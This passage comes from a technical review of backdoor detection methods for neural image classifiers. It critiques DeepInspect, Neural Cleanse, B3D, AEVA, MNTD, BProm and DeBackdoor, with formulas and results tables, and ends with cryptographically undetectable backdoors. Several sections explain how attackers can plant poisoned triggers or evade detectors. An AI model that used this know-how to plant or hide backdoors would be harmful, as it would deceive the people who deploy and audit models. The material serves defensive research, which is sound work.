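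Dong and colleagues later used a more efficient way to estimate gradients, and produced both synthetic images and triggers from queries alone. So a black-box method similar to DeepInspect is possible. But Chen and colleagues don't describe how to estimate gradients from queries, and their experiments don't show whether the generator would still learn from noisy estimates.

Most later papers that discuss whether DeepInspect is a black-box method conclude that it isn't. Dong and colleagues write that DeepInspect's "black-box" setting means having no clean dataset, and that the method still requires white-box access to gradients. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021), which introduced a detector that needs only the model's final labels, makes the same objection because DeepInspect uses the network's parameters to train its generator. *TRIGS* (2023) describes DeepInspect as needing the trained model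 but no clean data, and credits a later detector with extending the idea to the black-box case. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) doesn't classify DeepInspect, but it defines black-box access as being able to run a model but not manipulate or differentiate it. DeepInspect doesn't meet that definition because it uses gradient descent through the model.

Some later papers keep the original black-box label. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the DeepInspect paper, still classes DeepInspect as black-box and Neural Cleanse as white-box, although both methods follow gradients through the inspected model. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that DeepInspect doesn't assume direct access to the model because it doesn't retrain it.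 This argument is weak because Neural Cleanse doesn't retrain the model to detect a backdoor either.

A more charitable reading is that the defender never has to look at individual neurons or know how the layers fit together, because standard software computes the gradients automatically. A supplier could return gradients along with the confidence scores and keep the weights secret. But that would still give the defender much more than the confidence scores that Chen and colleagues list in their assumptions. In practice, DeepInspect suits someone who has downloaded a model's weights without any data, not someone who can only send queries to a company's web service. Chen and colleagues criticize Neural Cleanse partly because it needs white-box access, and the same objection applies to their own method.

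### Using the generator to repair a model

After flagging a target class, the defender can use the same generator to weaken the backdoor, which Chen and colleagues call model patching. They generate a range of triggers for the flagged class and add them to 15% of the substitute images, but keep each image's original label. For example, a substitute image for the class "stop sign" keeps that label even with a trigger for the speed-limit class on it. They set aside another 10% of the substitute images to choose settings such as the learning rate. Then they train the backdoored model for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the substitute images together with the ones carrying triggers. This teaches the model to ignore the reconstructed triggers and, if they resemble it closely enough, the attacker's trigger.

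In the five backdoored models, patching cut the success rate of the attacker's trigger from 97–100% to 7–10%. Test accuracy changed by at most one percentage point and rose in three of the five. Patching with real clean images instead of the substitutes could lower the success rate to about 3%.

All five patched models had deviation factors below 2, but this is weak evidence that the backdoors had gone, because the patching trained each model to resist the kind of trigger that DeepInspect searches for. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the models were safe to deploy is therefore too strong. In the face recogniser with the square trigger, the attacker's trigger still worked 9.7% of the time after patching, and an attacker who can try repeatedly with different photographs may need only one success.

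Patching also requires changing the model's weights, which users of a web service can't do. For this black-box setting, Dong and colleagues propose rejecting any input that carries the reconstructed trigger.

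## What DeepInspect found and missed, and what its zero false positives show

Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. They made two of the backdoored models with BadNets, adding about 10% manipulated images to the training data, and the other three with the attack of Liu and colleagues. All five had a deviation factor above the cutoff of 2, and every clean model stayed below it, so Chen and colleagues report false-positive and false-negative rates of 0%.

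| Model | Classes | Share of image under the trigger | Deviation factor | Factor after patching | Attack success after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 2% | 3.59 | 1.56 | 7.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 2% | 3.15 | 1.42 | 8.8% |
| ResNet-18 (general images) | 1,000 | 3% | 3.82 | 1.67 | 9.4% |
| VGGFace, square trigger | 2,622 | 7% | 6.91 | 1.79 | 9.7% |
| VGGFace, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 7% | 6.68 | 1.82 | 8.9% |

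The face recognisers had the highest deviation factors, even though they had the largest triggers and DeepInspect searches for small ones. Neural Cleanse had also found working triggers much smaller than the real ones in models of this kind, which may explain the result.

The attack success rate expected by chance differs between models. About one MNIST digit in ten belongs to the target class anyway, so the 7.4% success rate after patching may be no better than chance, depending on whether the test images included that class. The ResNet-18 model has 1,000 classes, so a trigger that had no effect would send only about 0.1% of images to the target. After patching, its trigger still worked on 9.4% of images, so patching weakened this backdoor without removing it.

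### Neural Cleanse without its clean images

Chen and colleagues also compared DeepInspect with Neural Cleanse, using Wang and colleagues' published code. To make the comparison equal, they gave Neural Cleanse the substitute images from model inversion instead of real ones. This is a fair test for a defender who has no data, but Neural Cleanse was designed to use real images. They report that the two methods detected backdoors comparably well when both had clean data, but they give no figures. So DeepInspect's advantage in the results below may come mostly from working better with poor images.

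The first comparison varied the size of the white square on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor when the square was 2, 12 or 16 pixels wide, and its score tended to fall as the square grew. DeepInspect detected the backdoor at every size. Wang and colleagues had found that detection failed beyond 14 pixels even with clean images, so the failure at 16 pixels is unsurprising. But they could detect a 12-pixel square, and a 2-pixel square should be the easiest to detect because moving an image into the target class takes the smallest change. Neural Cleanse may have missed these two sizes because the real triggers didn't work reliably on the substitute images.

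Neural Cleanse can also perform poorly when it has clean images. *TABOR* (2019), which introduced a competing detector, reports that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and location vary.

In the second comparison, one trigger had several target classes. Chen and colleagues labeled each triggered digit at random from a set of three, five or seven classes, and counted the attack as successful if the model predicted any class in the set. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time, though with seven targets even a clean model would score about 70% on an even mix of digits. Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors. DeepInspect detected those with three and five targets but missed the one with seven, so the claim of 0% false negatives holds only for the models with a single target.

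With seven small triggers among ten classes, the median is itself small, so the outlier test fails. In the other two models, at most five of the ten trigger sizes lie below the median. The test divides their distances from the median by 1.4826 times the third largest of those distances, so only the two largest can exceed the cutoff. DeepInspect can flag at most two classes per run, so it missed at least one of the three targets in one model and at least three of the five in the other. One flagged class is enough to reject a model, but repairing it requires knowing all the target classes.

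Guo and colleagues list DeepInspect among the detectors that don't work well when three or more of ten classes have backdoors. They didn't run DeepInspect themselves, but base this claim on a weakness shared by outlier tests of this kind. In their experiments, each target class had its own trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested only backdoors that work on inputs from every class. They suggest that DeepInspect could also detect clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels, by measuring the change needed to move inputs from each source class to each target class. They didn't test this. They concede that an attacker who knows the method could choose the source and target classes so that the trigger doesn't stand out as unusually small, although this might make the attack less effective.

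The third comparison measured speed. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on digits and 1.2 times faster on traffic signs, while DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on the 1,000-class model and 9.7 times faster on the face recognisers. These times include model inversion for both methods. DeepInspect's single generator saves time when there are many classes, and its auto-encoder helps more on the large models. Neural Cleanse couldn't use an auto-encoder because it reconstructs the mask and the pattern separately.

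Neural Cleanse has an early-stopping shortcut that made its analysis of the YouTube Face model four times faster. Chen and colleagues don't mention using it. If they didn't, and it would have saved as much time here, using it would have cut DeepInspect's speed advantage on the face recognisers from 9.7 times to about 2.4.

### From one class to a whole model

Chen and colleagues write that defenders can choose the significance level by moving the cutoff. However, this level applies only to a single class. For their cutoff of 2, it is about 2.3%, not the 5% they give, because DeepInspect ignores unusually large triggers.

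As with Neural Cleanse, the risk of flagging a clean model grows with its number of classes, N. If the trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed, it would be

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^N.

The table gives this chance for the models that Chen and colleagues tested, along with the cutoff that would reduce it to 5%.

| Classes | Clean classes flagged on average | Chance of flagging a clean model | Cutoff for a 5% chance | Factor of the backdoored model |
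|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | 2.57 | 3.59 |
| 43 | 1 | 63% | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| 1,000 | 23 | almost 100% | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| 2,622 | 60 | almost 100% | 4.11 | 6.91 and 6.68 |

Under these assumptions, there is about a 30% chance that both the clean digit model and the clean traffic-sign model would pass, so their results prove little either way. A clean model with 1,000 classes would pass only about once in ten billion tries, but it did pass, so the assumptions must be wrong.

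The real trigger sizes probably have a much shorter lower tail than a normal distribution. DeepInspect's hinge loss is 0 once a trigger shrinks to the threshold, and shrinking it further doesn't lower the loss, so extremely small triggers are less likely. If the sizes were spread evenly between two limits, for instance, the smallest of 1,000 would have a deviation factor of only about 1.35.

The test can thus have far fewer false positives than the calculation suggests. But a defender cannot work out the false-positive rate from the cutoff alone, because the rate depends on the shape of the tail, which may change with the architecture, the training data or the threshold in the hinge loss. To wrongly reject no more than 5% of clean models, the defender has to measure the rate on clean models similar to the one under inspection.

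Raising the cutoff as a precaution can make DeepInspect miss backdoors. With the cutoffs in the table, it would narrowly miss the backdoor in the 1,000-class model and barely detect the one in the traffic-sign model.

### Ten repeats are not ten models

DeepInspect's reported 0% false-positive rate is based on at most five clean models, or four if the two face recognisers share a clean counterpart. Like the five clean models in the Neural Cleanse tests, these are too few to rule out a high false-positive rate.

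Chen and colleagues repeated each detection experiment ten times and reported the averages. The generator starts from random weights, so the repeats show how stable the result is for one model. They don't show how DeepInspect would perform on a different clean model, which might have one class that is unusually easy to reach.

Averages can also hide false alarms. Suppose a clean model's deviation factor varies from run to run, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 (invented numbers). The mean is below the threshold of 2, but if the variation follows a normal distribution, a defender who runs the test once has about a one-in-six chance of rejecting the clean model.

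Later experiments used more models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes tests on ten clean and ten backdoored models per dataset, with five runs on each model, and reports detection accuracy over all runs. Counting every run avoids the problem with averages, but 50 runs on ten clean models still cover only ten models. Guo and colleagues tested their own detector, AEVA, on 240 clean models per dataset. They chose a cutoff of 4 using separate models, and AEVA still flagged between 0.8% and 4.6% of the clean models.

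A low false-positive rate on the researchers' own models may not carry over to other people's. *SecurityNet* (2023) tested three detectors on publicly available image classifiers. Two flagged no clean models, but the third, which reconstructs triggers, had a far higher false-positive rate than in its original paper. Users could dismiss these false alarms, but they had to inspect the reconstructed triggers by hand.

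Even a change in training settings can cause false positives. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models that initially flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, whereas the original false-positive rate had been measured on models that all shared one training recipe. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false positives.

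False-negative rates also depend on the test models. The 2025 experiments included backdoors made by poisoning only 0.1% of the training data. UNICORN, one of the detection methods tested, was 54% accurate on these, compared with the 95% its original paper reported for 5% poisoning. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and didn't vary that proportion, so their results don't show how well DeepInspect detects backdoors planted with very few examples.

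### A re-test with much lower scores

Few researchers seem to have tested DeepInspect again. Guo and colleagues compared AEVA with Neural Cleanse and one other detector, but not with DeepInspect, and Popovic and colleagues leave it out of a table of more than 20 earlier methods. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes DeepInspect as faster than Neural Cleanse on complex datasets, but says it appears to detect backdoors less well because it has no training data.

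Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested DeepInspect in *TrojanZoo*, an open-source platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences on image classifiers, which includes a new implementation of the detector. They made ten backdoored models for each of eight attacks, mainly using CIFAR-10, and scored how far the target class stood out from the others. As in the original papers, a score above 2 marks a class as suspicious.

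DeepInspect's average score was 0.54 for BadNets and 0.46 for the attack of Liu and colleagues, the two attacks it had detected in its original tests. It averaged no more than 0.76 for any of the eight attacks. At a cutoff of 2, it would have missed nearly all these backdoors. Neural Cleanse averaged 3.08 for BadNets and 2.69 for the Liu attack, and its average exceeded 2 for six of the eight attacks. It failed on an attack that adds a separate module to the network and one that optimises the trigger and the model together.

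The new implementation seems to differ from the original in several ways, some of which could have lowered the scores. Pang and colleagues measured the spread of trigger sizes on both sides of the median, whereas DeepInspect's test uses only the lower side. That could matter if a few clean classes had very large triggers, but the one-sided spread would have to be about a quarter of the two-sided one to lift the BadNets score from 0.54 to 2. Pang and colleagues also poisoned only 1% of the training data for BadNets, a tenth of the share Chen and colleagues used. Less poisoning may make backdoors weaker and harder to find, but Neural Cleanse found these backdoors in the same experiment.

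Poor substitute images are a less likely explanation. Pang and colleagues appear to list a 10% sample of the dataset and no model inversion in their settings for DeepInspect, so their version probably used real images. If so, it did worse than the original despite having better data.

The sizes of the reconstructed triggers suggest where DeepInspect went wrong. The real BadNets trigger was a three-by-three-pixel square with a norm of 9, and DeepInspect's reconstructions averaged 9.65. The generator had therefore found a small trigger for the target class, but the triggers it found for the clean classes were probably also fairly small, or varied so much in size that the target didn't stand out. However, Pang and colleagues write that they measured reconstructed triggers only for models that a defence had successfully detected, which is hard to reconcile with DeepInspect's scores.

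The running times also differ from the original results. In the re-test, DeepInspect took about 410 seconds per model and Neural Cleanse about 1,800, whereas Chen and colleagues had found Neural Cleanse faster on a ten-class model. This is another sign that the two implementations are not equivalent, so the re-test doesn't prove the original results wrong. But scores of 3.59 and 0.54 for the same kind of attack, both on ten-class models, suggest that DeepInspect's success depends heavily on the implementation, the dataset or the settings. A defender would need to test it on models with known backdoors before trusting a clean result.

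## Detectors that only query the model, 2019 to 2025

Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect use the gradients of the model they inspect, so neither can check a model that a company offers only as a web service. Five later detectors can, because they only send inputs to the suspect model and read its outputs. AEVA needs only the final label, while the other four need confidence scores. To make up for the missing gradients, some of these detectors train other models for comparison, and others send very many queries.

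### Learning from other models

MNTD, the oldest of the five, treats detection as ordinary classification of neural networks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, train many small models on the same task as the suspect one. Some of these shadow models are clean, and the others have many kinds of backdoors. The defender sends the same inputs to every shadow model and trains another network, the meta-classifier, to tell from the outputs which models have a backdoor. The training also adjusts the inputs to make the two groups easier to tell apart. This requires gradients only through the shadow models, which belong to the defender. The defender then sends the finished inputs to the suspect model and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier.

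MNTD assumes that the attacker's backdoor resembles those in the shadow models, but not that the trigger is small. Popovic and colleagues blame the assumed resemblance for MNTD's weaker results in their tests. An attacker who knows the meta-classifier could also train a backdoored model to fool it. To counter this, Xu and colleagues choose part of the detector at random when they run it and fine-tune the rest to match. This version reached an AUROC of about 0.9 against attackers with full access to the defence, but did slightly worse on ordinary backdoors.

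Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, use 20 shadow models, compared with the 256 they give for MNTD. (They are not the group behind NeuronInspect.) Their detector, BProm, relies on visual prompting, which gives an already trained classifier a new task by changing only its inputs. To make a photograph classifier read handwritten digits, for example, the defender puts a small picture of a digit in the middle of a full-size image and fills the border with noise. The defender assigns each digit to one of the classifier's classes, then adjusts the noise until the classifier chooses the right class as often as possible.

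BProm relies on the premise that a backdoored model adapts less well to a new task. In such a model, the target class's region of the input space touches the regions of all the other classes, and Huang and colleagues argue that this layout is hard to match to the classes of a clean task. They adapted backdoored CIFAR-10 models to STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on STL-10 was 33% with one target class, 24% with two and 23% with three.

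A clean model may also adapt badly, for instance if its original task was very different from the new one. BProm therefore learns a prompt for every shadow model and for the suspect model, and trains a meta-classifier on the resulting confidence scores. It finds the suspect model's prompt with an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. On CIFAR-10, BProm had an AUROC of 1.0 for both BadNets and a blended trigger, while MNTD had 0.92 and 0.955.

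The defender still needs some clean data from the suspect model's task to train the shadow models. Huang and colleagues used between 1% and 10% of the test set (100 to 1,000 images for CIFAR-10). Models trained on so few images are much less accurate than the suspect model, so a threshold that works for them may not work for the suspect model. BProm's threat model also covers only backdoors that send inputs of every class to one target. If a trigger works on a single source class, the target region need not touch all the others.

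### Estimating gradients from confidence scores

Dong and colleagues' detector, B3D, needs no shadow models. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a small mask m and a pattern p that move clean images into a suspected class. Neural Cleanse minimises F(m, p), the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the size of the mask. A defender who sees only the model's confidence scores can compute F for any mask and pattern, but cannot compute its gradient directly.

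B3D gets around this by drawing masks and patterns at random and adjusting the probabilities it draws them with:

m ~ Bernoulli(g(θₘ)), p = g(θₚ + σε), ε ~ N(0, 1)

The first formula means that each value in the mask is 1 with probability g(θₘ) and otherwise 0. The second adds random variation to the pattern, and σ, which Dong and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much. The function g(z) = (tanh z + 1)/2 turns any number into one between 0 and 1. B3D looks for the θₘ and θₚ with the lowest average loss, and estimates the two gradients it needs from k random draws each:

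gradient for θₘ ≈ (1/k) · Σ F(mⱼ, g(θₚ)) · 2(mⱼ − g(θₘ))

gradient for θₚ ≈ (1/(kσ)) · Σ F(g(θₘ), g(θₚ + σεⱼ)) · εⱼ

The factor 2(m − g) is the derivative of the log-probability of drawing m. The log-probability is m · log g + (1 − m) · log(1 − g), and the derivative of g is 2g(1 − g), so the g(1 − g) factors cancel.

Suppose a pixel has a 0.5 probability of being in the mask, and B3D draws only two masks. The mask with the pixel has a loss of 1, and the mask without it has a loss of 3. The estimate for this pixel is

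½ · [1 · 2(1 − 0.5) + 3 · 2(0 − 0.5)] = −1.

A negative gradient means that a higher θₘ lowers the loss, so B3D makes the pixel more likely to appear in the next masks. The other pixels also change between the two draws, so a gradient estimated from only two would be very unreliable. Dong and colleagues used 50 draws and found that 20 to 100 gave similar results.

With 50 draws for each gradient, one step takes 100 evaluations of F, each on a small batch of images, regardless of image size. Finite differences would give a less noisy gradient but would take more than 150,000 evaluations for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

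Dong and colleagues tested B3D on far more models than the early papers had used. They also tested B3D-SS, a version that replaces the clean images with 100 synthetic ones per class. Random noise was a poor starting point for synthesizing the larger ImageNet images, so they used pictures from a separate image generator, which must first be trained on real photographs. The table compares both versions with Neural Cleanse, which had access to gradients.

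| Dataset | Detector | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 8 of 50 | 2 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | B3D | 2 of 50 | 3 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | B3D-SS | 3 of 50 | 2 of 150 |
| GTSRB | all three | 0 of 43 | 0 of 129 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Neural Cleanse | 2 of 50 | 6 of 150 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | B3D | 0 of 50 | 8 of 150 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | B3D-SS | 1 of 50 | 8 of 150 |

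So losing the gradients did little harm in these tests. Dong and colleagues think B3D had fewer false positives on CIFAR-10 because its masks consist of zeros and ones. Neural Cleanse also allows values in between, so it can find a faint mask that covers much of the image but has a small norm. In one clean model, the Neural Cleanse mask for one class had a norm of 20.5, while the norms for the other classes ranged from 30 to 45. That gives the class an anomaly index of about 4.3, above the usual cutoff of 2.

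However, the advantage may not be general. When Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with another architecture, VGG-16, Neural Cleanse and B3D each flagged one clean model in 50, and B3D-SS flagged three.

B3D was less reliable at identifying the target class than at detecting that a model had a backdoor. In 33 of the 43 traffic-sign models with a one-pixel trigger, it flagged other classes along with the real target. Dong and colleagues count these as successes, and suggest that poisoning can also create shortcuts to other classes. The extra classes don't matter to someone who only wants to reject backdoored models, but they make repair harder.

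A reconstructed trigger can also help filter inputs while the model is in use. The defender adds the trigger to each incoming image and compares the model's scores before and after. The scores change sharply for a clean image but hardly change for one that carries the attacker's trigger, because the model already assigns it to the target class. With B3D's triggers, this filter had an AUROC between 0.98 and 0.996 on the three datasets.

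Like Neural Cleanse, B3D assumes that the trigger is one small patch that works on every image, so it misses the same kinds of backdoor. Dong and colleagues tested it on a blended attack and caught all 50 models, but the trigger was a translucent square of three by three pixels. The test doesn't show whether B3D can detect a translucent pattern spread over the whole image. B3D also caught 47 of 50 models with a clean-label backdoor.

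### Working from labels alone

If the model returns only a label, which most small changes leave as it was, B3D's search has little to guide it. AEVA, the detector of Guo and colleagues, therefore doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It takes individual clean images, computes the change μ that would push each one into the suspected class, and checks whether most of this change falls on a few pixels. The change comes from minimising

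ℓ(φ(x + μ), t) + λ · ‖μ‖₁,

where φ(x + μ) is the model's confidence in the suspected class t for the altered image. In a clean model, the change tends to spread over much of the image. In a backdoored model, it should concentrate where the trigger goes, since those pixels have the most influence on the target class.

Guo and colleagues prove this for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The model's gradient points along its weights for every image, so μ does too. As the number of poisoned examples grows without limit, training puts nearly all the weight on the trigger's pixels. The proof extends to a type of kernel regression, but not to ordinary deep networks. It also applies to a training set in which poisoned examples vastly outnumber clean ones, whereas the test models were trained on about 10% poisoned data. The proof therefore helps motivate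 the method, but AEVA is better judged by its experiments.

To estimate a gradient from labels, AEVA first moves the image to the boundary of the suspected class t, where small changes do affect the label. It mixes the image x with an image xₜ that the model already assigns to that class:

x ← (1 − α) · x + α · xₜ

A binary search finds the α at which the label is about to change. AEVA then adds many small random changes uᵢ to the mixed image and computes

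(1/N) · Σ S(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ,

where S is 1 if the model returns the label t and −1 if it returns any other. The changes that led to the target label count positively and the rest negatively, so their average points roughly towards the target class. Guo and colleagues use N = 200 changes with δ = 0.01, and subtract the average of S from each value to reduce the noise.

An image's adversarial peak is the largest value in μ as a share of the total change. One image is not enough for a decision. In a test on one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, 47% of the peaks for the target class were no larger than those for the clean classes. Guo and colleagues therefore take the highest peak among several images. If the images were independent, the chance that six images would all have peaks that low would be 0.47⁶, or about 1%. This estimate assumes that the highest clean peak stays fixed, but it would probably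 rise with a larger sample of clean images.

For each suspected class, AEVA takes a batch of 40 images from each of the other classes, finds the highest peak in each batch and adds the peaks together. It then applies the median absolute deviation test to the sums. Guo and colleagues built 240 clean and 240 backdoored models for each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean models flagged (of 240) | Backdoored models correctly identified (of 240) |
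|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 220 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6 | 232 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 2 | 232 |

The AEVA paper counts a backdoored model as correctly identified only if the method flags the target class and no other. By that rule, B3D would have scored 87% on its backdoored CIFAR-10 models instead of 98%. So AEVA's figures are better than they look beside B3D's, although the two papers used different triggers and training settings.

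The number of queries AEVA needs is a serious practical problem. With ten classes, AEVA tests each class as a target using 40 images from each of the other nine, so it has 3,600 changes to compute. Estimating the gradient once for each change takes 720,000 queries, or 12 minutes at 1,000 queries per second, and this is only one step of the search. With 200 classes, one step takes 318 million queries, or almost four days. The defender can avoid most of these queries by using images from fewer classes. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA still detected most backdoors with images from only eight of the 200 classes.

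AEVA fails on large triggers because the change spreads over more pixels, which lowers the peak. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy was at least 72% for square triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels (about 5% of the image), but it could no longer identify the target class for large ones. Several triggers for the same class have a similar effect. With three, AEVA identified only 48% of the backdoored models. Summing the five largest values in μ, instead of using only the largest, raised this to 88%.

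Guo and colleagues also tested a "watermark" attack, but its trigger was again a small square, though a faint one. They argue that a faint trigger over the whole image is impractical because a model that reacts to it will also react to random noise. In their experiment, slight noise changed the label of 68% of ordinary images when the trigger covered the whole image, compared with 0.2% for a clean model. Adding slight noise and counting label changes could therefore be an extra test for such backdoors, and it would need little compute. When the trigger covered a quarter of the image, however, noise changed only 6% of labels, so an attacker could use a fairly large trigger and still avoid most of the instability.

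### Searching for triggers by type

Popovic and colleagues designed DeBackdoor to find triggers that B3D and AEVA exclude. Its defender draws up a list of trigger types, called templates, and searches each one separately:

- A patch has a position, a shape and a pixel pattern.
- A blended trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.
- A filter changes the colours.
- A warp bends the image slightly according to a small grid of displacements.

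For each template and target class, DeBackdoor limits the trigger's size in advance and searches for the trigger with the highest attack success rate. Neural Cleanse instead requires a 99% success rate and searches for the smallest trigger that reaches it. DeBackdoor reports a backdoor if any trigger succeeds more than about 95% of the time. Because it doesn't compare classes with one another, it needs no outlier test and can handle models with several target classes.

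The success rate itself is a poor guide for a search because it changes only when an image switches class. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth version, which Popovic and colleagues call the continuous attack success rate:

cASR = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · d(x)))

Here d(x) is the target class's score on the altered image minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose λ is 10 and a trigger gives the target class a score of 0.3 when the leading class has 0.6, so the image contributes 0.05. If a small change to the trigger moves the two scores to 0.4 and 0.5, the contribution rises to 0.27. The ordinary success rate would be zero in both cases, so it couldn't guide the search toward the better trigger.

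Popovic and colleagues report that λ = 0.6 worked best, which doesn't fit their formula. Scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so with that λ the formula can never exceed 0.65, yet they report values above 99%. They may have used the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities, which can differ by much more. A defender can recover the differences between raw scores from the logarithms of the confidence scores, so using raw scores wouldn't require any extra access.

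DeBackdoor searches for a trigger using simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a random change, such as moving a patch or altering one of its pixels. It keeps the change if the cASR goes up. If the cASR goes down, it still keeps the change often at first, but almost never towards the end. A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck on a mediocre trigger that no single change improves.

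Popovic and colleagues point out that simulated annealing provably reaches the best solution if it runs for long enough, but this guarantee has little bearing on a search of only 10,000 steps, so the results matter more. At 32 images per step, the search takes at least 320,000 queries per class. This took about a minute on one graphics processor for the larger models, and would take over five minutes through a service that handles 1,000 queries per second.

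#### Results on patches and image-wide triggers

The main test used 2,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. The backdoored classifiers started as clean models and were trained to stay statistically similar to them. Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on 125 clean and 62 backdoored models for each trigger type in each of four datasets. The AUROC was 1.0 for triggers blended across the whole image on all four datasets, and for patch triggers on three. DeBackdoor did better than B3D, AEVA and all 39 competition entries, the best of which had learned from the weights of 1,000 labelled models.

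On handwritten digits, the AUROC for patches fell to 0.9. Some of the attackers' patches were 10 by 10 pixels in an image of 28 by 28, so DeBackdoor had to search patches of that size, which are large enough to redraw the digit. The triggers DeBackdoor found for clean models lay in the middle of the image, and every target class it got wrong in the backdoored models was an 8, which is easy to make out of other digits. If the defender sets the size limit too high, the search causes false positives by finding triggers that work almost every time on clean models, and if the limit is too low, the search cannot find a large trigger.

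#### Triggers that differ from image to image

Popovic and colleagues also tested the detectors on two attacks that alter each image differently. WaNet warps the image, while LIRA uses a neural network to generate faint noise for each image. Against WaNet, AEVA did little better than chance, and B3D beat chance only on handwritten digits. DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.0 against both attacks on all three datasets.

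The WaNet result depends on the defender's knowledge of the attack. The warp template follows WaNet's own formula, and the search uses the grid sizes that WaNet's inventors recommend. An attacker who warped the image by a different rule might escape detection. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which recognises the kinds of attack on its list and may miss a new one.

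Popovic and colleagues had no exact template for LIRA, so they searched for a fixed noise pattern instead. This worked because the backdoored models also responded to some fixed patterns that the attacker had not planned. The triggers it found were weaker, though. On traffic signs, in the version of LIRA that gives each class its own target, their average cASR was 59% in backdoored models and 10% in clean ones. That difference is clear to someone who can see both groups, but a defender with a single model and the usual cutoff of 95% would miss most of these backdoors. Popovic and colleagues advise lowering the cutoff when a template is only approximate. But the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and a lower cutoff would increase the risk of false alarms in the other searches.

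#### Triggers that work on one class

DeBackdoor can search for backdoors that work on only one source class by using images from that class alone. The table shows the share of these backdoored models that it detected, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet, 20 classes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88% (4%) | 100% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
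| Blended | 97% (4%) | 76% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (2%) |
| Colour filter | 100% (0%) | 74% (4%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Neural Cleanse caught at most 33% of the backdoored models in each of these twelve settings. DeBackdoor also caught every model with a natural trigger, where a picture of a ram in a green meadow set off the backdoor but other pictures of rams did not. The next best method caught 62% of these models. DeBackdoor flagged no clean models in that test.

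The gaps in the traffic-sign column may be hard to close because the search takes so long. A defender who doesn't know the source class may have to search all 1,806 pairs of source and target classes. That would take about 30 hours at one minute per search, the time Popovic and colleagues report for patches. If every class has its own target, as in one version of BadNets, the defender can find the backdoor by searching from a single source class.

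DeBackdoor's developers made all these comparisons themselves, and their templates suited most of the attacks they chose. The results are still good evidence that DeBackdoor outperforms B3D and AEVA on patches and blended triggers, since the models came from a public competition. In later work, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) needs no data or gradients but feeds noise into the model's final layers, while *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies query-only detection to language models.

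### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A better search can find more triggers, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a classifier of any type can give it a backdoor that no efficient detector can find through queries. "Efficient" has its usual cryptographic meaning, that the detector's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the secret key.

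The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is data that shows who approved a message, and a signature scheme is secure if nobody without the secret key can forge a signature in a feasible amount of time. Nobody has proved that such schemes exist, but software updates and secure websites rely on them and would also be at risk if the assumption were wrong.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains undetectability as a guarantee that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Any efficient query-only detector must therefore flag these backdoored models at almost the same rate as clean ones. If it flags 5% of clean models, it will catch about 5% of the backdoored ones, and its AUROC will be about 0.5. Lowering the threshold raises both rates by about the same amount.

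The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. B3D and DeBackdoor rely on the fact that ordinary backdoored models also respond to inexact triggers, and their results on hundreds of models are consistent with the theorem. The attacker in the theorem also controls the finished model. An attacker who only adds poisoned images to a dataset that others use for training has much less control over the rule the model learns. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

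A defender with the weights may still be able to find a backdoor that queries cannot reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which the defender sees the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. The proof covers only certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features of the input, and the main example also assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. In that example, the attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their theorems don't establish this for a defender who has the weights of an ordinary deep network.

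## Backdoors in recurrent text classifiers and the first search for trigger words, 2019 to 2020

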